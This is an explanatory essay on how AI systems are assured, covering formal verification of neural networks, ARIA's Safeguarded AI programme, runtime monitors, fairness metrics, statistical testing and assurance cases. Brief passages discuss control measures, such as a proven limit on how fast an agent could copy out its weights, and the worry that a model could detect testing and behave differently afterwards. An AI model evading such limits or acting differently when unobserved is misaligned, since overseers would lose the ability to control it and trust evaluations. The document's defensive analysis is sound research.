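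Each component has a scale of strength, which for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is level 1. At level 6, the verifier runs a search that would cover every possible input if it went on forever, and at level 8 it can also report how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for level 8 or above. An ordinary yes-or-no proof belongs at level 9, with a bound of zero, so they count it as quantitative too.

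The bound is only zero relative to the world model, which may be wrong. They give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof covering n steps will satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.001, that is about 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. Keeping it at 0.99 over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it, presumably from data.

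One objection is that the world, and especially people, may be too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, rightly it seems, that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This second reply is less reassuring, because people may be unable to audit a model inside an AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

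They handle human behaviour by having the world model list a set of things people might do and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. Seshia and colleagues had already noted, for city traffic, that if this set is too broad, the verifier reports many accidents that would never happen. For example, if pedestrians may do anything at all, no moving car is safe. More recently, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) presents a research vision, supported by some early results, in which agents learn models that are both accurate and open to formal analysis.

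The worked examples of guaranteed safe AI vary a lot in how formal they are. The specification for translating a program from C to Rust is that both programs behave equivalently and that the new one lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The specification for a medical assistant, to "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment, is a goal stated in plain English. Specifications are hard to write in every field, but nobody yet knows what a formal version of the medical one would look like.

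### Where the programme stands in 2026

Dalrymple took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

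The plan has since changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the necessary abilities would arrive anyway. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put cybersecurity first. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

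The new goal is to have AI agents write software, hardware designs and models that come with proofs, so the proofs are mostly about what AI systems produce and less about how they behave. This ambition is narrower, but it has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Formally verified components in that programme withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

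### Proving that small changes leave a decision alone

Other researchers apply the strict standard directly to neural networks, usually for much smaller claims. A common one is local robustness: no small change to a given input x₀ alters the network's decision. For a chosen radius ε, this means

class(x) = class(x₀) for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each feature.

In an image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels, so the property rules out a change of label from slight noise.

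Here is a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 1).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers as they are. Suppose the sign of f(x) decides between two classes, x₀ is 1 and ε is 0.1. The claim is then that f(x) is positive for every x from 0.9 to 1.1. Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many points, but interval arithmetic can:

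1. 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Both ends are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.
2. x − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. The difference is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The whole interval from 0.7 to 1.2 is positive, which proves the claim for every point. The bound is sound because each step keeps every value that could occur, though it may also add values that can't.

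The bound is also loose, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. When x is below 1, the second unit is off and f(x) = 2x − 1, which rises from 0.8 to 1. Above 1, both units are on and f(x) = x, which reaches 1.1, so the true range is 0.8 to 1.1. An output of 0.7 would require x to be 0.9 for the first unit and 1.1 for the second at the same time.

Further layers make this worse, because each one starts from bounds that are already too wide. Add a layer that computes

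g(x) = ReLU(f(x)) − ReLU(f(x) − 0.5).

Since f(x) is always above 0.5 here, g(x) is exactly 0.5 everywhere. But interval arithmetic uses only the range from 0.7 to 1.2, so it bounds g(x) between 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The output is still positive, but interval arithmetic can no longer prove it. One more layer of the same kind gives a range from −0.5 to 1. The right verdict is then "unknown", since the method has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

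Verifiers regain precision by splitting the problem into cases. If the tool treats x below 1 and x above 1 separately, each case fixes which units are on, and the tool gets the exact range of f. But the number of cases can double with every unit that might be on or off, so 300 such units give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on all of them.

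Much current research looks for methods between crude intervals and a full case split. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, finds two standard families of approximation overly conservative. An exact reformulation exists, but it is NP-hard to solve. In experiments, Rosen's compromise gave consistently tighter bounds than one of the standard methods and often matched the exact answer.

Even a correct method can yield a false certificate when run on a computer, because the proof treats the network as a function on exact real numbers and the program rounds them. In *Azkaban*, Baluta (2026) found that earlier protocols based on zero-knowledge proofs had overlooked this problem, which zero-knowledge proofs make worse. Such proofs let a company show that its model has a property without revealing the model. Baluta's system uses interval analysis that stays sound despite rounding, and it can certify both robustness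 and individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar treatment.

### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual competition compares the verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in Lisbon. The organisers run all the tools themselves on standard hardware, with networks and specifications in common file formats, and compare how well they scale and how fast they are. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

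The networks in the competition have ranged from small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on ε. If ε is tiny, most units stay on or off and the tool has few cases to split, so a large network with a tiny ε can be easier to verify than a small one with a larger ε. Still, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

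A robustness certificate also covers only one input and its close neighbours, and a network can be robust around a photograph that it labels wrongly. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, contrasts the small numerical changes in such proofs with the rain, fog and altered road scenes that cause trouble in practice. Wing had asked for robustness to changes like rotating or darkening an image. A tool can attempt a proof for rotation by up to ten degrees because that change has an exact definition, but a proof about fog first needs a mathematical model of fog.

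### Explanations with a proof

One part of transparency, the explanation of individual decisions, can be formalised, although Wing suspects that transparency may not be formalisable at all. A formal explanation, or abductive explanation, of a decision is a minimal set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that no feature in the set can be left out.

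Suppose a bank's model uses three yes-or-no features: high income, no debts, and a long time in the same job. It approves an application if income is high and at least one of the other two holds. An applicant has all three and gets the loan.

| Features held fixed | Can the decision change? | Formal explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| income, debts, job | no | no, because one feature is unnecessary |
| income, debts | no | yes |
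| income, job | no | yes |
| debts, job | yes, if income is low | no |
| income | yes, with debts and a short time in the job | no |

"You have a high income and no debts" is therefore a proven explanation, meaning that this model gives a loan to anyone with those two features. The heatmaps in Nauta and colleagues' review come with no such guarantee.

The example also has two correct explanations, and the definition does not rank them, so a bank could show whichever it prefers. Free features may also take combinations of values that never occur in real life, such as twenty years in the same job at the age of 25, which can make an explanation longer than necessary.

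With three yes-or-no features, a person can check all eight combinations. For a neural network, checking whether the decision can change when certain features vary is a verification problem, much like robustness. A robustness proof lets every feature change slightly, whereas here some features can take any value and the rest stay fixed. A common method starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if freeing it could change the decision. This takes one verification per feature, so a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit needs 784, and a 224-by-224-pixel photograph needs 50,176 even if the tool treats each pixel's three colours as one feature. The resulting explanation is minimal but may not be the smallest possible one, which is even harder to find.

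Researchers have therefore worked mostly with tables of data and small images. VeriX, a tool that Wu, Wu and Barrett presented in 2023, computes explanations for networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. It limits how much the values of the free pixels may change, so its guarantee is weaker than the one the full definition requires. An explanation made of 200 pixels may also be correct without helping anyone who reads it, because the proof is about the model and doesn't show that people can understand the explanation.

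### What two standards accept as formal evidence

Standards bodies have had to decide which analyses count as formal. DO-333, published in 2011, supplements DO-178C for developers who want to use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests of aircraft software. It defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The notation must have mathematically defined syntax and semantics, and the developer must justify the assumptions. The analysis must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it is false.

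By this definition, the interval calculation above is formal. A simulation that looks for violations and finds none is not formal, even if it works from a formal specification. DO-333 is stricter than Seshia and colleagues, and stricter than the Common Criteria's grades, which concern only how a description is expressed. But it was not written for neural networks. It supplements a standard under which developers trace every piece of code to a requirement, which is hard to do for millions of trained weights.

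ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, is about neural networks specifically and describes how to assess their robustness with formal methods. It covers four kinds of property:

- stability: whether the decision stays the same across a region of inputs
- sensitivity: how much the output varies when the inputs do
- relevance: how much individual inputs contribute to the output
- reachability: which states a system can get into when a network acts repeatedly

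The interval proof is evidence of stability, while formal explanations deal with something close to relevance. The assessor still has to choose the region, and a proof of stability can be valid even if its region is too small to be useful.

### The objection of scale

A critic can accept all of this and still object that it does not work for the systems people worry about most. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of that meeting, describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee under stated assumptions, but concludes that it could not provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems with the models and methods of the time. This conclusion carries extra weight because Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, who were on the planning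 committee, and Dalrymple, who was a contributor, all co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI.

That judgement still fits the plans of 2026. Ammann doubts that a direct proof will always be feasible even for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable, which is a far narrower task than a chatbot's. The thesis proposes learned certificates instead. A classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If that number always falls as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the system must settle down. AI can search for such a function, and a small, trusted program then checks it, which takes much less computation than finding it.

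One reply to the objection is to prove something about the whole system instead of the network. Nobody can write a formal specification of "recognise a pedestrian", but "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is simple and doesn't mention machine learning. Seshia and colleagues recommend such end-to-end specifications. A proof that a car meets one will still depend on assumptions, for example about how many vehicles are nearby or how they are driven. Seshia and colleagues want designers to look for assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives, so that it can detect when the proof no longer applies.

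Another reply is to verify the ordinary software around the model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts in industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. The experts ranked formal verification of security properties ninth for importance and outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. One proposed project is a network with a proven limit on how much data an AI agent can send out. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out takes at least 100 days, regardless of the agent's intentions or abilities. The proof is about the network's software, so the model's size doesn't affect it. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to make such proofs much cheaper. (The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents.) However, an agent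 can still do plenty of harm within its permissions, such as giving bad medical advice, which a data limit won't prevent.

### Monitoring against a specification

Developers can also leave the network unproven and check its behaviour while it runs. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measurements should change over time. One of their examples is

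G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F₍₀, ₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8)).

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the given interval". The formula requires that whenever an object the system classifies as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the system's confidence must rise above 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A tool turns such formulas into a small program that monitors the network's inputs and outputs and raises an alarm when they break the rule. The car can then brake or switch to a simpler controller.

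One test of the monitor used a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 ordinary scenes, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult scenes, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of the 29, low sun blinded the camera, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared. With only 31 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion the monitor catches is about 79 to 99 per cent.

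In both misses, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor did not flag the error. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. This is easy to check in a simulator, which has a record of what every object is, but a car on a real road has no such record. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* named this lack of ground truth as the main limit of run-time monitoring. A second sensor could help, but it can also be wrong.

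The problem is smaller when the rule mentions only things that the system already records. Cano Córdoba extends shields, the components that override unsafe actions, to fairness between groups. A fairness shield watches a series of decisions and changes some of them to keep bias within a set limit by the end of a fixed period, while intervening as little as possible. For the loan classifier, the shield would need each applicant's recorded sex and the model's decision, and the bank has both. The shield could therefore guarantee that approval rates for men and women differ by at most 0.05 over the period, even if nobody can explain how the classifier works. It could not guarantee that loans go to the people who would repay them, because the bank learns who repays only years later and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

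## The view that a measured quantity with a stated error is enough

People who evaluate AI systems statistically usually accept a less strict standard than proof. They count a description of an assurance method as formal if it specifies a quantity, the population it refers to, an estimator (the rule for calculating a figure from data) and the error of that figure. The loan team's random sample with its confidence interval meets this standard, even though the team never looks at the classifier's formula.

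The main argument for this view is that measurement works for any system people can run, including models far too large to verify. Proofs need measurement too, for example to check the data or to estimate how often a world model is wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at two decades of work on software reliability, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) regret that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which only a count could show.

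Each of the four parts prevents a particular misunderstanding:

| Part | In the loan check | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | the difference between men's and women's approval rates | another team may compare error rates instead and reach the opposite verdict |
| Population | all applications the bank received last year | nobody knows whether the figure applies to next year or to another bank |
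| Estimator | the difference between the two rates in a random sample | two teams can get different figures from the same data |
| Error | a 95 per cent confidence interval | a gap that arose by chance looks the same as a real one |

The estimator is easy to overlook. Suppose the classifier approves 500 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women, but the team took half of each sample from rural branches, which receive a fifth of the bank's applications. At city branches, the classifier approved 52 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women, and at rural branches 48 and 47 per cent. The unweighted gap is 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.05. If the team weights the branches by their share of applications, the rates become 51.2 and 45.4 per cent and the gap is 0.058, which is over the limit.

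### Three quantities called fairness

Naming the quantity is difficult because "fair to men and women" can mean several things. Here, A is the applicant's sex, Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval), and Y is whether the applicant would repay (1 for yes).

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) compares this to the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The loan team's limit uses a difference instead of a ratio, which matters when approvals are rare. A bank that approves 5 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women has a gap of only 0.04, but women get loans at a fifth of the men's rate.

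Equalised odds, the criterion introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

Men and women who would repay must have the same chance of approval, and so must men and women who would not.

Calibration is about scores. If the model gives each applicant a score S, meant as the probability of repayment, then the score must be right in both groups:

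P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = s for every score s.

Under calibration, 80 per cent of the women with a score of 0.8 should repay, and so should 80 per cent of the men with that score. Predictive value parity is a similar criterion for yes-or-no decisions. It requires that approved men and women repay at the same rate, and that refused men and women would have defaulted at the same rate. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes it as a weaker version of calibration.

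One classifier can meet one of these criteria exactly and miss the others. In this invented case, the outcome for every applicant is known:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 520 |
| Would repay, and approved | 420 | 364 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 80 | 96 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 46% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 70% | 70% |
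| Approval rate among those who would not | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 84% | 79% |

Equalised odds holds, but demographic parity fails by 0.04, and predictive value parity fails too. A more accurate classifier would not necessarily come closer to demographic parity, since a perfect one would approve 600 men and 520 women, doubling the gap. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* counts this as a flaw of the criterion, though someone who attributes the difference in repayment to past discrimination may disagree.

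The criteria also need different data. A bank can check demographic parity from its decisions alone, but equalised odds also requires the outcomes of refused applicants. The bank would have to estimate these or approve some risky applicants at random. A team that writes "we will measure equalised odds" may therefore have no estimator for it.

### What 2,000 applications can show

Now suppose the team did draw its 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random from last year's applications, and again found 500 and 460 approvals. The standard error of the gap is

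√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 1000) ≈ 0.022,

and the 95 per cent interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.022, or about −0.004 to 0.084. These data are compatible with no gap at all and with one well above the limit. The team hasn't shown that the classifier meets the limit of 0.05, and it hasn't shown that it breaks it either.

For the whole interval to lie below 0.05, its half-width has to shrink from 0.044 to 0.01. With the same approval rates, this takes

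1.96² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.01² ≈ 19,100

applications from each group, so about 20,000. Even that may disappoint the team. If the true gap is 0.04, the measured gap will be larger than that about half the time, and the classifier will then fail. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 39,000 applications per group.

Equalised odds requires more data because it divides the sample further. In the table, the comparison of applicants who would repay uses 600 men and 520 women. Their approval rates are identical, but the interval around the zero gap extends about 0.054 in each direction. A sample of this size therefore could not show that a classifier meets a limit of 0.05, even if the classifier were perfectly equal.

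### Scores on a fixed test and scores beyond it

A bank with too few applications could run the classifier on all of them. It would then know last year's gap without sampling error, but it would still have only a sample from which to estimate the gap among people who might apply next year.

Language-model benchmarks have the same ambiguity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A model that always answers the same 100 of 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 100 wrong has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 50 per cent. Its generalised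 accuracy is 50 per cent, give or take 7 points, because it might have done better or worse on another 200 questions.

Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the usual error formula (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions) is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about whether one model beats another and both be right, if they mean different kinds of accuracy and don't say which.

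The publication also recommends generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model treats the probability p of a correct answer as a contest between the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

This gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. It can also reveal differences that do not show up in an average. A group of models scored roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the logic task, the models were less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, which would matter to a user who relies on a single answer.

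Ordinary practice falls well short of this standard. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that almost none of the tools for small-scale AI evaluation quantify uncertainty, although proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals. Many of these tools rely on LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. The paper warns most strongly against running significance tests on the judges' raw scores. For numerical scores, false positives are most likely when raters agree closely, presumably because a small but steady bias in the judge then looks like a real difference.

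### No failures in 3,000 trials

Safety tests often produce a count of zero, and the gap formula is no use there, since it would give an error of zero as well. The standard alternative is the rule of three. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

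(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Three thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.001. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 trials would have no failures. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would still fail a thousand times a day at a rate of 0.001.

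Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The true rate may be far below the 3/n limit.

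One failure raises the ceiling to about 4.7/n, so the team would need roughly 4,700 trials to support the same 0.001. Fixing the fault creates a new system, and the team can count the earlier clean trials as evidence about it only if the repair changed nothing else.

The trials also have to be independent. If a team writes ten versions of each of 300 prompts, it has 3,000 trials. But if the model handles all ten versions of a prompt the same way, only 300 of the trials count as independent, and the bound is 0.01. Evaluators can correct for such clusters, as Miller did in a report for Anthropic. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) names that report as one of only two earlier works that extend uncertainty estimates from single answers to a language model's overall reliability.

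### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the failure probability claimed, and for the most critical systems it becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail, and testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait 114 years. To support the requirement with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to run the system without failure for three times as long.

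Software normally improves during testing as developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after they removed 23. But later bugs cause failures ever more rarely, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

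Running several independently written versions of a program side by side doesn't solve the problem either. The versions may fail on the same difficult inputs, and nobody can test whether they fail independently when failures are so rare. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also concluded that the available kinds of evidence fall short of the most demanding requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

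Computing has since become much cheaper, which helps with part of the problem. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to it in 2011, they accepted that engineers can now simulate very long tests, and they rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system. The remaining doubt is about the simulator and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. An AI developer can easily run a million prompts and have an LLM judge grade the answers. If the judge finds no failures, the rule gives a failure rate of at most 0.000003. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the real bound is twice as high. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the million prompts provide no bound on that kind.

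Another way past the limit is to combine a test with a proof. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, joint work with Littlewood, puts the failure rate that people can establish by testing at around 10⁻³. He considers a nuclear shutdown system with two channels, either of which can stop the reactor. One is complex, and tests support a failure probability of 10⁻³. The other is simple, and its developers have verified it formally, so that the chance of its having any fault at all is 10⁻³. Allowing 10⁻⁵ for mistakes that affect both channels, such as misunderstood requirements, the system fails on demand with a probability of about

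10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

This is almost a hundred times better than the tested channel alone. But the figures for the verified channel and the shared mistakes are expert judgements, and the shared mistakes account for most of the result. Such judgements have a mixed record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told an engineering workshop that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates are "so often wrong".

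### When deployment differs from the test

All of these bounds apply to the population the trials came from. Suppose a driving system never fails in dry weather and fails on 2 per cent of wet trips. If 1 per cent of the test trips are wet, its failure rate is 0.0002. In a city where 30 per cent of trips are wet, the same system's failure rate is 0.006, thirty times higher.

Here the developers could correct the figure, because they know the failure rate for each kind of weather and can look up how often it rains. They can't do this for conditions the test left out. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of medicine, where each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data.

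Hostile users are a harder case because they look for inputs that fail. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in 2,000. A program that draws 10,000 prompts at random from the same population has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such response, and a skilled attacker won't choose prompts at random. The average failure rate is valid for ordinary users, but for attackers the team would have to measure something else, such as how much effort a successful attack takes. And if a model can detect that it is being tested, as Dalrymple and colleagues fear, even a sample with exactly the right mix of prompts may not represent its behaviour afterwards.

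### A precise number for the wrong thing

A quantity measured on a perfect sample may still not capture what people care about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a distinction from the social sciences between a construct and its measurement. A construct is an abstraction that can't be observed directly, such as health need or creditworthiness, so researchers need a measurement model to link it to things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of that construct.

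A measurement consists of the true value plus a systematic error and a random error, and averaging over a larger sample reduces only the random error. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of heights on dating websites, where both sexes exaggerate but men do so more often and by larger amounts. The average of a million profiles would have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong height, and comparing the averages for men and women would overstate the difference between them.

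Their most serious example comes from American healthcare, where prediction models select patients for programmes that offer extra care. Many of these models use expected cost as a measure of need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still estimate needs wrongly. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black.

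Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects:

- face validity: do the measurements look plausible?
- content validity: do they cover the whole construct, and only that?
- convergent validity: do they agree with established measures of it?
- discriminant validity: do they accidentally capture a different construct?
- predictive validity: do they predict related facts that were not used to produce them?
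- hypothesis validity: do they support what researchers already expect about the construct?
- consequential validity: what happens to people when somebody uses the measurements?

Care costs have face validity because they look like a plausible measure of need. They lack content validity because they also depend on access to care, and they lack predictive validity because Black and white patients with the same expected costs were not equally healthy. The bias benchmark BBQ seems to have a problem with discriminant validity because its scores may largely reflect reasoning ability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to LLM judges.

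Fairness is an even harder construct than need because people disagree about what it is. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, which American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, which violates equalised odds. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk score went on to reoffend equally often. Both sides had named a quantity and could calculate it, and later papers proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a dispute about values, which the mathematics hides from the people the tool affects.

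### Stating and testing the measurement model

The reply to this objection is that a measurement model can itself be part of the formal description. Jacobs and Wallach support this reply. They want researchers to keep measuring abstractions, but to state and test their assumptions before using the results. One such assumption is that need equals cost, which Obermeyer and colleagues refuted by also measuring patients' actual health and comparing it with their expected costs.

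A bank could do something similar. If it treats a missed payment as a sign that a customer was not creditworthy, it assumes that the two are linked in the same way for men and women. It can test this assumption against other indicators, such as customers' income after rent or their record with other lenders. In *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, Kraus and Kern use structural equation models, which infer an unobserved quantity from several observed ones, to construct both the inputs of a decision system and the outcome it predicts. They compare versions of these models, including some that preserve differences between groups, in simulations and on a real application.

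This reply is good but limited. Whether to preserve a difference between groups depends on whether it is real or a product of the measurement, and the data may fit both explanations. Agreement with other measures can also mislead. COMPAS counts an arrest as a new offence, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, and all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as offences.

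The practice is also new. In its ARIA 0.1 pilot (unrelated to the British agency of the same name), NIST combined several kinds of data into measures of target constructs. It had not yet formalised the mathematics of this combination or worked out how to carry the measurement uncertainty through to the final result.

Jacobs and Wallach themselves treat validity as a matter of degree that has to be supported with critical reasoning, and consequential validity includes asking what kind of world we want. A bank can show statistically that its approval rates differ by less than 0.05. To show that its lending is therefore fair, it also has to argue that approval rates are the right thing to compare, and somebody has to judge that argument.

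## The view that a structured argument judged by people is enough

Nobody can prove or measure the bank's last step, from similar approval rates to fair lending. People who work with assurance cases accept this, and ask the developer to write down the whole argument and other people to judge whether it is coherent. On this view, such an argument is already an adequate description of how someone checked a system. It counts as formal in Graydon's syntactic sense.

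One reason to prefer arguments to fixed rules is that rules go out of date. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) recounts how a British committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain then began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions in a safety case.

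An argument can also combine kinds of evidence that would be too weak alone. Butler and Finelli showed that tests alone cannot establish that failure rates are low enough for aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that regulators certify airliners anyway and that the safety record supports their decisions. Regulators can do this because they also know, for example, how the developers specified and reviewed the software. An assurance case can include an explanation of why such facts matter.

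Relying on people to judge the argument makes the method less repeatable. A second team can follow the argument and identify the exact step it rejects, but two competent teams may still reach different verdicts.

### A small case for a medical classifier

Suppose a clinic wants a classifier to examine photographs of moles and pick out the patients who need to see a dermatologist urgently. The developer might write this case:

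- Claim 1: At this clinic, the classifier will miss no more melanomas than a dermatologist would.
  - Argument: Results on the test photographs are a good guide to results at the clinic.
    - Claim 2: On the test photographs, the classifier missed no more melanomas than dermatologists who looked at the same photographs.
      - Evidence: the test report, with a biopsy result for every mole.
    - Claim 3: The test photographs resemble the ones the clinic takes.
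      - Evidence: a comparison of the patients' ages and skin tones and of the cameras.

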